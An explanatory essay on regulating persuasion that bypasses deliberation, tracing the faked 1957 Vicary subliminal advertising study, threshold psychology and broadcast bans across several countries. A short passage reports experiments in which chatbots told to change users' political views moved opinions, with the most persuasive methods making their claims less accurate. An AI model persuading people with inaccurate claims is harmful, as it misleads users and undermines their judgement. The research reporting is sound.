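# Regulating AI persuasion that bypasses deliberation: lessons from subliminal advertising

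## What it means to influence someone without their deliberation

Deliberation is the conscious weighing of reasons for and against a belief or choice. Most attempts to change a person's mind rely on it at least in part. An advertiser names a price or a campaigner cites a voting record, and the listener decides how much that matters. Deliberation-bypassing influence changes a belief or choice without that weighing. It became a public worry in the 1950s because of advertisements supposedly too brief to notice, which were called "subliminal". Lawmakers have since raised the same worry about artificial intelligence, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain "subliminal techniques" by name. People still disagree about what counts as bypassing deliberation.

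A subliminal advertisement might flash "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen for a few milliseconds during a film, without anyone in the audience noticing. The market researcher James Vicary claimed in 1957 to have raised sales this way, but he later admitted that he had faked the study, according to Scientific American's *A Short History of the Rise, Fall and Rise of Subliminal Messaging*.

In the other case, a person spends ten minutes chatting with a chatbot whose operator has told it to change the person's mind on a political issue. The chatbot argues openly, with facts, figures and answers to objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes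 on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and for one model more than a third of the effect remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), newer models were more persuasive than even professional political canvassers.

A law against bypassing deliberation seems to apply most clearly to the flashed word, because the audience never gets a chance to weigh it, but the word may have no effect. The chatbot's effect is large and well measured, yet it offers reasons that people can deliberate about. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made the models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. People can weigh such claims carefully even when they are false.

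How lawmakers should define the influence they want to regulate is a separate question from what evidence they should have before they make a rule. A subliminally flashed word fits almost any definition of bypassing deliberation, but the study used to show that it works was faked. There is good evidence that chatbots influence people, but it is hard to define when that influence bypasses deliberation.

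### Persuasion, manipulation and priming

Philosophers mostly use "persuasion" to mean giving someone evidence or arguments that the person can examine and reject. Experimenters use it more loosely, for any change of opinion that a message causes, by any means. When Hackenburg and colleagues report a persuasive effect, they mean that people who had the persuasive conversation ended up with a different average opinion from people who did not. That difference doesn't measure how much anyone deliberated.

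Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because it is hidden, tricks the person or exploits a weakness, and accounts differ on which of these is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that writers typically distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. Most of the entry's examples are everyday ones, such as guilt trips, nagging, and making people doubt their own judgement. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way people commonly imagine, because the message would change what someone did without their deliberating about it.

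A definition built on that example is very strict, though. Someone manipulated by a guilt trip usually knows what the other person is doing, thinks it over, and gives in anyway, so manipulation and bypassing overlap but are not the same. Rival definitions of bypassing range from the complete absence of reasoning to the presence of any non-rational element in it.

Priming is a more modest form of influence, in which exposure to one stimulus changes the response to a later one. For example, people respond faster to the word "table" if they have just seen "chair" (Kiefer, Adams and Zovko, 2012, *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*). To keep people from noticing the earlier word (the prime), experimenters show it for a few hundredths of a second and immediately cover it with another image (the mask). *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* describes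 a classic experiment in which the prime was the name of a colour and participants then had to identify the colour of a patch. They were quicker when the hidden word matched the patch and slower when it did not. The hidden word did influence them, but identifying a colour faster is very different from deciding to buy a drink.

### The two thresholds

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) defines "subliminal" using a simple model from earlier work by Still and Still. Every stimulus has an intensity, such as its loudness, brightness or duration. The objective threshold (O) is the lowest intensity at which the stimulus has a measurable effect on behaviour, and the subjective threshold (S) is the lowest at which the person is aware of having perceived it. A stimulus of intensity *i* is subliminal when O < *i* < S, meaning it is strong enough to affect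 behaviour but too weak for the person to notice.

By definition, a stimulus below both thresholds cannot affect anyone. A word flashed too briefly for the eye to detect at all, for example, cannot increase drink sales. This is easy to forget because a message sounds more sinister the harder it is to see. Making a message fainter hides it better but eventually leaves it with no effect. If S is not above O, a stimulus cannot be subliminal at any intensity.

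To test whether a stimulus influences people without their awareness, a researcher asks them whether they perceived it and compares their behaviour with that of people who never received it. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a study in which drivers got information about their energy consumption through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The data suggested that they drove more economically on the routes with vibrations, even when they reported being unaware of them. The model does not imply that a subliminal stimulus is harmful.

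In laboratory studies, a person who reports seeing nothing may have glimpsed something but not felt sure enough to say so. The psychologist C. W. Eriksen raised this objection in 1960, and *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers then turned to forced guessing. They show a word or a face, make the person choose between answers, and treat the person as unaware only if the choices are no better than chance. They also call this point the objective threshold, but they use the term differently from Still and Still. In their usage, a stimulus below the threshold might still prime a response, and many experiments have looked for such priming. In Still and Still's usage, any priming shows that the stimulus has already passed the threshold. This definition suits a regulator better because it is about effects.

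Psychologists also disagree about how wide the gap is. In some of the experiments that Jimenez and colleagues review, self-reports and forced guesses gave about the same threshold once the researchers put them on a common scale. In others the thresholds differed, in either direction. If they matched for every kind of effect on behaviour, there would be no subliminal influence to ban. Some sceptics think we should assume this until someone proves otherwise.

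A common statistical mistake has probably exaggerated the gap between what people's brains process and what they consciously see. Researchers find that people's guesses about a stimulus do not differ significantly from chance, but that another measure, such as reaction time or brain response, does show an effect. They conclude that the brain processed the stimulus without awareness. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, which reanalyzed 16 brain-imaging studies, points out that researchers draw this conclusion without directly comparing the sensitivity of the two measures. A noisy guessing test can miss a weak ability to see the stimulus.

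The idea of a fixed threshold is out of date in the study of perception, according to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*. Its replacement, signal detection theory, measures separately how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how readily that person says "yes, I saw it". The two-threshold model is best treated as a simplification that is good enough for defining terms but not for predicting what a particular viewer will see.

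### The same flash, different people

Even if the gap exists, its limits differ from person to person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Detecting Rapidly Presented Fearful Faces*, showed 42 young adults a fearful or neutral face for 17 milliseconds, covered it with a scrambled image, and asked which expression they had seen. Thirty-seven of them did better than chance and five did not. Accuracy on the fearful faces ranged from 42.5% to 99.2%, although everyone saw the same pictures on the same kind of screen. Someone who is right 99% of the time is in a very different position from someone who is guessing blindly, even though a correct answer doesn't prove awareness.

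A brief exposure does not by itself make a stimulus subliminal, and people differ in how long an exposure they need. *Sentio ergo est* describes an experiment in which one group, the "overachievers", recognised fearful faces shown for 33 milliseconds, while "underachievers" still failed at 67. *Subliminal Priming* cites evidence that people can detect the meaning of pictures shown in a rapid stream for 13 milliseconds each.

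Thresholds also vary within one person. Woods, Philbeck and Wirtz (2013), in *Hyper-Arousal Decreases Human Visual Thresholds*, had volunteers put a foot in ice water for 50 seconds, a standard way to raise arousal. Before the ice water, they needed a gap of 3.7 centimetres to tell which of two rods about six metres away was nearer, and afterwards they needed 2.8 centimetres. Thresholds did not change for volunteers who used room-temperature water. Each group had only 17 people, but a second experiment, on visual contrast, gave the same pattern.

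Tiredness seems to have the opposite effect. In *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention*, 23 people watched for target pictures, and their hit rate fell from 91% when rested to 75% after a night without sleep, with no significant rise in false alarms. The experiment measured attention rather than a threshold, so its support is indirect.

Attention also changes whether an unnoticed stimulus has any effect at all. Kiefer and colleagues cued people to attend to a stream of images either when a hidden prime appeared or a second too early. They report that a brain measure of priming showed an effect only when the prime fell inside the window of attention. Current intentions matter too. Hidden shapes sped up people's responses when they had to judge the target's shape, but not when they had to judge its colour. So the objective threshold moves as well as the subjective one, and a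 viewer who is busy with something else may be less likely to notice a message and less open to its influence.

A stimulus is subliminal only for a particular person at a particular moment, as Bermúdez and colleagues also observe. When a broadcaster flashes a word at a million viewers, some may see it, some may respond without seeing it, and a great many may be unaffected. A viewer might also move from one group to another within a day. Regulators can set a clear limit that is easy to enforce, such as a minimum time on screen, but it will not match each viewer's thresholds.

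Every word the chatbot writes is far above both thresholds for anyone who can read. If the user misses something about the conversation, it must be the operator's purpose, the method, or the effect on the user's own opinions, rather than the stimulus. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei Technologies funded, would stretch the word "subliminal" to cover these too.

### Reading an effect size

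Whether an influence should be regulated by law depends partly on how large its effect is. Researchers who study subliminal messages often report effect size as a correlation, *r*, while those who study chatbots usually report a shift in percentage points.

In an invented example, a cinema randomly splits 200 customers into two groups of 100. One group watches a film with a hidden advertisement for a drink, and the other watches the same film without it. Afterwards, 55 people in the first group buy the drink, compared with 45 in the second, a shift of 10 percentage points.

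A correlation expresses how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. Here the two things are seeing the advertisement and buying a drink. If everyone who saw it bought a drink and nobody else did, *r* would be 1. For a two-by-two count like this one, the calculation multiplies the cases that fit the pattern (55 exposed buyers, 55 unexposed non-buyers), subtracts the product of the cases that do not (45 and 45), and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals, which are all 100:

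*r* = (55 × 55 − 45 × 45) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10

Here, *r* = 0.10 corresponds to a ten-point shift only because the groups are equal in size and half of all the customers bought a drink. If 15 people had bought one in the exposed group and 5 in the other, the shift would still be ten points, but *r* would be about 0.17. Correlations can also describe results that don't involve choices. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, found *r* = 0.40 between people's skill at spotting fearful faces and the size of a brain response to them.

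Researchers use percentage points to report two different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 points. That is a count of people, as in the cinema. The points in Hackenburg and colleagues are differences in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, so a shift of 10 could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. One measure cannot substitute for the other, because in the petition experiments the conditions that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most.

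Relative percentages can make a difference in persuasion sound larger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models instructed to pack in information shifted opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models given only the basic instruction. The difference can be correctly reported as 2.3 points or 27%, but headlines will use the 27%.

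## The 1957 subliminal advertising claim and how it was exposed

On 12 September 1957, James Vicary launched the Subliminal Projection Company at a press conference in New York. He told reporters that he had tested its product for six weeks in a New Jersey cinema, which later accounts place in Fort Lee. He said an extra projector had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" over the film for 1/3000 of a second every five seconds. He reported that popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, with a total audience of 45,699 over the six weeks (Messaris, 2013, *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*).

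Some later accounts swap the two figures. The Wall Street Journal's story from the day after the press conference, reprinted in Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, gives increases of 57.7% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola. An extract from a BBC article in the Australian trade magazine B&T reverses them. In November, the trade weekly Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) gave 57.5% for popcorn, the figure most histories use. Other details also changed in later accounts. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives the length of the flashes as three milliseconds, which is nine times too long. *Picnic*, the film now usually named, was added to the story later.

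Vicary was selling the projection process. He had applied for patents on it, Billboard (1957) reported, and he wanted to take it to television. According to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, he said the flashes worked only as a reminder and could not make people do anything they didn't already want to do. He seems to have expected the public to be pleased, since invisible advertisements could replace annoying ones.

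Nobody outside the company could check the results because Vicary refused to release his data or even say which cinema he had used. The Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pressed him in 1958 for the data and a full description of his procedure, but he never published either. Pratkanis (1992) notes in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* that one of the most detailed accounts of the study appeared in Senior Scholastic, a magazine for schoolchildren.

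The test also had no control. Vicary compared sales during the six weeks with the cinema's usual sales, so hot weather, a popular film or a bigger crowd could have produced the rise. He could have run the projector at randomly chosen showings and compared sales per customer with those at the other showings. There is no sign in the reports that he did. Scientific American reported in August 1958 that three psychologists at the University of Michigan had dismissed the test as vague and uncontrolled.

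### Why people believed it

Vance Packard's book *The Hidden Persuaders* had come out a few months earlier and become a bestseller. It introduced the American public to motivation research, in which advertisers hired psychologists to look for unconscious reasons why people buy things, according to the media scholar Mark Crispin Miller in WNYC Studios' *Spur of the Moment*. Rogers and Smith's *Public Perceptions of Subliminal Advertising* notes that Packard had also written about "subthreshold effects" before anyone had heard of "subliminal advertising". His readers already believed that advertisers were trying to reach the unconscious mind. Vicary claimed to have a machine that could do this, and he gave sales figures to one decimal place as evidence.

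The best-known motivation researcher was Ernest Dichter, a Viennese psychologist who told Chrysler that American men saw a car as either a wife or a mistress. Messaris points out that what people know about Dichter's achievements must ultimately have come from Dichter or others in advertising, all of whom had services to sell. Vicary's claims call for the same caution. Packard and other critics of advertising had little incentive to question such claims, because their warnings carried more weight if the techniques worked.

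The Cold War made the story more frightening. Americans had worried about brainwashing since the Korean War, and if a hidden message could sell popcorn, it might also sell a politician or an ideology. Norman Cousins opened his Saturday Review editorial with "Welcome to 1984". The Nation called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, and a few citizens complained to the Federal Trade Commission that someone might use the technique to brainwash Americans with foreign ideologies. In 1958 Aldous Huxley imagined a future dictator installing subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals.

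The Wall Street Journal's reporter wrote that sales "reportedly" rose and that, "it is claimed", customers crowded into the lobby, but angrier commentators mostly dropped these qualifications. *A virtual social H‐bomb*, a 2010 history of the controversy, concludes that many of the reactions were "wildly overblown".

Some people in advertising and broadcasting doubted the claim from the start. In December 1957 the agency executive Walter Weir (Weir, in *Subliminal Projection*) argued that no sensible businessman would pay for a weak message when a strong one cost the same. He quoted a market researcher who found it odd that advertisers who had struggled for years to get people to notice brand names would now buy expensive equipment to stop them noticing. Weir had seen the process demonstrated and thought the words would disappear altogether against a white background, as in a film about climbing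 Everest.

FCC engineers pointed out that the shortest image television could transmit lasted about 1/30 of a second, a hundred times longer than Vicary's flash, so viewers would probably notice something even if they couldn't read it. Vicary told Broadcasting Telecasting that his company had found a way around this problem, but he declined to describe it.

### Demonstrations and tests, 1957–58

On 13 January 1958 Vicary's company demonstrated the process in Washington to the FCC and members of Congress, and then to the press. Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958) reported the next day that the company flashed "Eat popcorn" over a picture every five seconds, then blacked out the picture so the audience could see the words. It did the same with "Fight polio". Each demonstration took about four minutes, and nobody saw a flash. Vicary said any broadcaster using the process should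 announce it before and after the programme and show viewers the message openly, which would make it "ethical". The three big television networks had already banned it.

The flashes in Washington lasted a twentieth of a second, 150 times as long as the ones Vicary said he had used in the cinema. When Messaris added the two slogans to a clip from *Picnic* for a thirtieth of a second each, the flashes were noticeable, though not always readable. If nobody noticed the longer flashes in Washington, the company had presumably made the words very faint. The demonstration could show only that an audience might miss a message. Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* recounts that one senator joked that he wanted a hot dog, but nobody measured whether the message had any effect. An FCC commissioner said of Vicary's demonstrations, "I refuse to get excited about it—I don't think it works."

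Early in 1958, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) ran a test that did measure behaviour. It flashed the words "Phone now" 352 times during *Close-Up*, a popular half-hour programme on Sunday nights. This was about once every five seconds, the interval Vicary claimed to have used. Pratkanis reports that telephone use did not go up and nobody called the station. The CBC asked viewers to guess the message, and none of them got it right. Viewers sent close to 500 letters according to Pratkanis, who cites a 1958 report of the test, or "thousands" according to The Straight Dope. Almost half of the people who wrote in said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the programme. They had probably heard about Vicary's popcorn claim and assumed that this message was about food too.

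The CBC's test was the best of the early ones, because a popular programme has so many viewers that even a small effect should have shown up in telephone traffic. But the CBC had announced the test publicly, so viewers knew that a message was coming. Television also could not reproduce a flash of 1/3000 of a second. And if subliminal messages only remind people of what they already want, as Vicary said, telling viewers to phone without saying whom was a poor way to test them.

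Smaller trials found no effect either. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that a television station in Bangor, Maine, broadcast subliminal messages for two months with no visible result. In February 1958, about 300 broadcasters and advertising people in San Francisco watched a film containing a repeated hidden advertisement for Coca-Cola, then filled in a questionnaire. Television Digest (1958) reported that Chrysler and Wrigley's gum were the most common guesses and that nobody named Coca-Cola. Thirty-two people said they felt thirsty, but the organisers did not show the film without the message to a second audience, so it is unclear whether that number was high.

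Later that year, a panel at the American Psychological Association's convention saw no "visible danger to the general public" in the technique and little chance that it would ever work.

### How the claim fell apart

Henry Link, the president of the Psychological Corporation, challenged Vicary to repeat his test under controlled conditions, supervised by an independent research firm. Pratkanis writes that purchases of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not change. This result is poorly documented, though it would otherwise be the most damaging evidence against Vicary. Pratkanis's only source for it is an article Weir published in 1984, about 25 years later. Weir worked in advertising at the time of the test and may have known what happened, but he had also argued publicly against subliminal projection since 1957. Pratkanis gives no date, place or sales figures for the repeat, so the account is best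 treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

Vicary's 1962 interview with Fred Danzig of Advertising Age is better evidence. He called the technique a "gimmick", as Reason (2000) recounts, and said that the company "hadn't done any research, except what was needed for filing for a patent". He also said that he had only a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful", and should not have used it for promotion.

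In the parts of this interview that Pratkanis and Reason quote, Vicary admits that he had a little data and made too much of it. He does not say that he invented the sales figures or that he never put a projector in the cinema. Many writers go further and describe the interview as a confession of fraud. Pratkanis says Vicary announced that the study was a fabrication, and Reason calls the study a hoax. As Pratkanis points out, though, Vicary's statement can't be reconciled with a six-week test on 45,699 people.

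Thirty years later Stuart Rogers, who had been a psychology student near New York when the story broke, went to the cinema and asked the manager about the test. The manager told him it had never happened, and Rogers published this in Public Relations Quarterly in the winter of 1992–93. Business Insider adds that the manager had never heard of Vicary and that the cinema was too small for the audience Vicary claimed, which was 45,699 people in six weeks, or nearly 1,100 a day. The historian Charles Acland, whose book Messaris reviews, thinks the number may have been a "wild estimate".

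Some writers conclude that there was no test at all, including UnHerd's, who says the study was "made up out of whole cloth". But according to the BBC article in B&T, the cinema's manager told Motion Picture Daily that the experiment had made no difference to sales, which implies that there was an experiment. If the article is accurate, the manager's statement dates from much closer to the events than Rogers's inquiry does. Vicary's mention of "a small amount of data" also fits a small trial better than no trial, though the data could have come from somewhere other than Fort Lee.

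It remains uncertain whether Vicary ever flashed a message in the cinema, and nobody has ever produced the sales records. Even if he did flash one, his announcement was false, because he described a large and successful study but later said he had no data worth reporting.

### Wilson Bryan Key and the ice cubes

By 1962 the Subliminal Projection Company had closed and public anxiety had died down. Wilson Bryan Key, who had taught at the University of Western Ontario, revived the anxiety in 1973 with his book *Subliminal Seduction*. Key claimed that advertisers routinely hid words and sexual images in printed advertisements. His most famous example was a Gilbey's gin advertisement that showed four ice cubes in a tall glass. Anyone who traces the reflections on the bottom three cubes can make out the letters S, E and X. Key also found the word "sex" on Ritz crackers.

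This technique is very different from Vicary's. The ice cubes stay on the page as long as the reader looks, and the letters are easy to see once someone points them out. Readers miss them because their attention is elsewhere, or because the letters are only chance patterns in the reflections. Key had no good way to tell a hidden word from a coincidence, since people who look long enough at ice, cake frosting or a cracker will find shapes in it.

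Key did offer some evidence that the images worked. He showed the gin advertisement to more than a thousand people, and 62% reported feeling "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". Pratkanis points out that Key had no control group. Key did not show other people the advertisement without the hidden word, so he could not know whether the word had increased that percentage, reduced it or done nothing. Vicary's claim also lacked a control group.

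The advertising industry answered Key mostly with ridicule. At a government hearing in 1981, a representative of the agencies' trade association described him as someone for whom a phallic symbol was "anything longer than it is wide". Appel reports that the association also ran a newspaper advertisement joking that people had been searching its picture of ice cubes for breasts since 1957. The date comes from Vicary's claim and the ice cubes from Key's, so even the industry's rebuttal conflated the two stories. *The Answer is No*, a 1994 survey of advertising practitioners and their clients by Rogers and Seiler, concluded that the industry did not use subliminal advertising, although respondents who did use it would have had good reason to deny it.

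### Why the belief survived

Nine months after Vicary's story broke, 41% of Americans in one survey had heard of subliminal advertising. By the early 1980s the figure was 81%, and more than two thirds of those people thought it was effective at selling products, according to the polls Pratkanis cites. So more than half of everyone surveyed thought it worked, some twenty years after the Advertising Age interview. According to Rogers and Seiler, at least three quarters of American adults thought advertisers were using it.

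Belief in subliminal advertising probably persisted partly because the correction reached far fewer people than the claim. Vicary's announcement was national news, while his retraction came five years later in a trade paper. Schools also spread the belief. About half of Pratkanis's students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said they had learned about subliminal persuasion in high school, and many of them had been sent to the library to look for hidden images in magazines.

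The idea of subliminal advertising is also hard to disprove from everyday experience, because viewers wouldn't expect to notice a hidden message even if a film contained one. According to Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, only the person who put the message there can know about it, which makes it easy to imagine a conspiracy. In 1984 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on "subliminal communication technology", where witnesses suggested that hidden messages could encourage good driving or manipulate people's thoughts.

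Acland is more sympathetic to the public than most writers on the subject. He argues that people came to use "subliminal" to express a wider unease about new media, whose influence they could feel but not easily explain. He compares this with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The invasion was fictional, but listeners in 1938 had good reason to fear new weapons. On this view, people could be wrong about the popcorn claim and still have a reasonable worry about the media, although that worry is not evidence that hidden messages work.

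In 1900, decades before Vicary, the psychologist Knight Dunlap reported that shadows too faint to see could change how long a line appeared to be. Two other teams tried and failed to replicate the result in 1907 and 1908, but a 1913 advertising textbook still presented the effect as proof that subliminal influence was a powerful tool for advertisers. By the early 1990s, Vicary's study was similarly cited as proof in the market for self-help tapes with hidden messages, which was worth more than $50 million a year. When Pratkanis asked one manufacturer for evidence that his tapes worked, the man was surprised that a psychologist would need to ask and told him about Vicary's popcorn and Coke study.

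## What the broadcast bans prohibited, and on what evidence

Broadcasters began to restrict subliminal messages less than two months after Vicary's press conference, and almost five years before he admitted how little data he had. On 6 November 1957, the board that reviewed the American television industry's voluntary code issued a warning about "subliminal perception". Broadcasting Telecasting's *NARTB Warns on SP, 'Horror'* (1957) reported that the board asked stations to refer to it any proposal to use the process, and that nobody was to use or experiment with the process until the board had considered the matter. The board had not yet reviewed the process, so its resolution did not depend on whether the process worked.

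The board's parent body, the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, made the ban permanent in May 1958 by writing it into its television and radio codes. In *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, Schiller (1982–83) complains that the association provided no means of enforcement and never looked for violations. He believed that hidden messages were everywhere and could make people ill, and he wanted much tougher rules. He is an unreliable source on the messages' effects, but his account of the regulators is useful because he quotes their documents and telephoned their staff.

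In a letter to the 20 or so members of Congress who had written to the FCC, its chairman, John Doerfer, mentioned trade reports that someone had already used the subliminal process on television. Representative William Dawson of Utah immediately demanded an injunction. Broadcasting Telecasting reported in *Subliminal Scare Stirs Congressmen* that it had checked in Washington and New York and found no station that had used the process. According to *Rep. Wm. Dawson Favors Study of TV Experiment*, a Utah newspaper report, Dawson wanted the FCC to prohibit the process until it had been fully studied, because stations were in "limbo" and did not know whether they could use it.

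The FCC may have had the power to act against hidden advertisements. Time reported Doerfer as saying the commission would still have to decide whether it had any control over them. That same year, however, the commission told Senator Charles Potter that the Communications Act of 1934 gave it several grounds for acting, including its general power to regulate broadcasting in the public interest. It chose to issue a public notice suggesting that stations proceed with "caution".

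On 18 February 1958, five weeks after Vicary's company demonstrated the process in Washington, Representative Wright of Texas introduced a bill to outlaw subliminal advertising on television. The maximum penalty for each offence, according to Television Digest, was a $5,000 fine, 30 days in prison, or both. Schiller counts two such bills in the House, and both died in committee. Appel thinks the demonstration made the issue seem less urgent. She quotes the trade magazine Printers' Ink, which joked that the officials had gone to see something invisible, had not seen it, and "seemed satisfied". The industry's own ban in May probably also gave Congress less reason to act.

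### Britain and Hong Kong, 1958–64

In March 1958, David Eccles, the President of Britain's Board of Trade, told the House of Commons that the law already prohibited subliminal advertising on television. The National Archives' *Subliminal advertising* reproduces a confidential letter from that October which shows that the government was less certain in private. Television Wales and the West (TWW), a new commercial station, had been flashing the words "keep watching" at its viewers. Charles Hill, a fellow minister, wrote the letter to the Postmaster General, Ernest Marples, whose department oversaw broadcasting. Hill did not know whether Eccles had taken legal advice before answering, and he suggested asking the government's lawyers.

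The Post Office relied on a paragraph of the Television Act 1954 that required advertisements to be clearly distinguishable as advertisements. An advertisement that nobody notices fails that test, whether or not it sells anything. But "keep watching" was the station's message to its own viewers, so it was unclear whether the paragraph applied. According to Hill's letter, the Post Office thought one could "perhaps" rely instead on the regulator's duty to keep out anything likely to offend public feeling.

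Marples sounded much surer when he answered a question in Parliament on 5 November. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of debates, he said that subliminal advertising would break the 1954 Act. He added that the Independent Television Authority, which regulated commercial television, prohibited all subliminal transmissions, with the possible exception of a scientific programme that examined the technique openly. TWW had assured the Authority that viewers could plainly see its sign and that the company had stopped using it on 21 October. Hill's letter, written on 22 October, gives 16 December as the date of the slogan's withdrawal. Neither document explains the difference or mentions a penalty.

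The following day another MP, John Stonehouse, praised the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising for declaring these "sinister techniques" to be "professionally unacceptable". He asked Eccles to ban them from every kind of communication, and to do something about American horror films that used them. Eccles replied that cinemas were a matter for local licensing authorities and that a general ban was not his department's job, according to Hansard. When an opposition member asked whether the Prime Minister's advertising staff were using subliminal techniques, Eccles said the Prime Minister had no need of them. In these answers, neither minister cited an experiment or claimed that the technique worked.

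The UK Parliament's *Television Act 1963* required the Authority to draw up a code that named the "methods of advertising to be prohibited" and to ensure that advertisements complied. Parliament consolidated it with the 1954 Act the following year. The British rule on hidden messages covered any "technical device" that used very brief images "or any other means" to exploit "the possibility of conveying a message" to people, or otherwise influencing their minds, without their being "aware or fully aware" of what had been done.

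This wording requires only that the device exploit a possibility, so nobody has to prove that a message influenced a viewer. It also covers much more than flashed words. Someone who sees an image clearly but does not realise that it is meant to influence them might not be "fully aware, of what has been done". Read literally, the rule could cover a good deal of ordinary advertising, and the main limit is that it applies only to a "technical device".

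Hong Kong, then a British colony, adopted a far narrower definition. The *Television (Advertising) Regulations, 1964* prohibited subliminal advertising and defined it as material not broadcast for long enough "to enable a person to obtain a conscious picture" of it. This definition does not depend on the advertiser's purpose or the viewer's behaviour, so it covers a flash as short as Vicary's even if the flash could not affect sales. It does not cover a message that stays on the screen for a minute but is too faint to see, which is probably how Vicary's company hid its words in Washington. The definition also refers to "a person" as if everyone needed the same amount of time to see an image consciously.

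### The toy advertisement and the FCC's 1974 notice

Shortly before Christmas 1973, viewers complained to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a television advertisement for a toy called Husker-Du. The advertisement contained the hidden message "Get it". The company behind it, the Premium Corporation of America, blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at a production house in Minneapolis and voluntarily withdrew it. According to an advertising industry representative whom Schiller quotes, the toy did not sell well.

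As late as 1971, the FCC had told broadcasters that they could use subliminal messages in entertainment programmes, because the law against unidentified sponsors applied only to commercials. But on 24 January 1974 it announced in a public notice that broadcasters who used "subliminal perception" techniques were acting against the public interest. It gave its reason in one sentence: "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

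The FCC therefore avoided the question of whether subliminal messages work. Vicary had disowned his data twelve years earlier, and the commission did not need other data because it objected to the broadcaster's attempt to influence viewers without their knowledge. This makes the ban hard to refute with experiments, since an attempt can be deceptive even if it has no effect. Nor can anyone cite the notice as official recognition that subliminal messages work.

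The notice did not have the legal force of a rule and set no fine, but Appel explains that a station that ignored it risked trouble when its licence came up for renewal. The FCC repeated its position in an information bulletin in 1977 and has never replaced it with anything stronger. The Code of Federal Regulations entry *Subliminal perception*, current to January 2025, only cites those two documents.

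When Schiller called the FCC in September 1981, a compliance officer told him that "no one has been caught doing it yet". The FCC routinely passed complaints on to the FTC, which polices deceptive advertising. An FTC lawyer referred Schiller back to the FCC's notice. The lawyer said the FTC had no rule on subliminal messages and, under the general law, would need proof that someone had used the technique intentionally and that it had a significant impact on commerce.

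That second requirement would be very hard to meet for a technique that may not work. It is the closest any of these regimes comes to an effects test, and it comes from general advertising law rather than from a ban on subliminal messages. Schiller thought the FTC could do more than its lawyer suggested, because courts had found it enough that an advertisement was reasonably likely to mislead vulnerable consumers. He also found a gap in the statute, which exempted broadcasters and advertising agencies from its penalties for false advertising as long as they told the FTC who had ordered the advertisement.

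### Canada, the European Union and Australia

Schiller lists Canada, along with Belgium, England, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, as having completely prohibited subliminal messages by the early 1980s, but he does not give the wording of any ban. Canada's present rules are less explicit than his list suggests. The programme-content section of the Government of Canada's *Television Broadcasting Regulations, 1987* (1987), as amended, forbids stations to broadcast anything illegal, abusive comment about protected groups, obscene or profane material, and false or misleading news. It does not mention subliminal messages, so a case under it would have to show that the message broke some other law.

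The European Community's 1989 directive on television, known as Television without Frontiers, banned subliminal techniques in advertising with a single sentence. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which replaced it, has almost the same sentence in Article 9 but applies it to all "audiovisual commercial communications", which include advertising in on-demand services as well as on television. Grady, in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, presents the ban as a 2018 addition, though it dates from 1989.

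A directive binds the member states, which must then impose the rule on media companies through national law. Article 9 does not require proof of intent, effect or harm, and it does not define a subliminal technique. Grady, who opposes such bans, objects that people do not agree on what "subliminal" means. That disagreement has mattered little for television, where everyone has roughly the same technique in mind, a word flashed on screen. It matters more now that the European Commission has pointed to the audiovisual ban in explaining the AI Act (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

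Australia's rule came from the commercial television industry's code of practice. The 2004 version prohibited any programme from using a technique "which attempts to convey information to the viewer" through messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". Crikey's *Back to the 50s the Age and subliminal advertising* (2008) quotes the clause in full. The clause covered programmes as well as advertisements, so a station could not avoid it by hiding a message in the entertainment, as American stations could in 1971. It banned attempts whether or not they succeeded, and the word "near" extended the ban to some messages that viewers could see.

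### The wordings compared

| Rule | Who is bound | Technique | Must viewers be unaware? | Must there be intent? | Must there be an effect or harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' resolution, 1957 | Stations that follow the industry code | "Subliminal perception" | Implied by the term | No | No |
| British rule under the 1960s system | Commercial television and its advertisers | Brief images or any other technical device | Yes, or not "fully aware" | Partly: the device must "exploit" a possibility | No, a possibility is enough |
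| Hong Kong regulations, 1964 | Television broadcasters | Advertising shown too briefly for a "conscious picture" | Yes, judged by time on screen | No | No |
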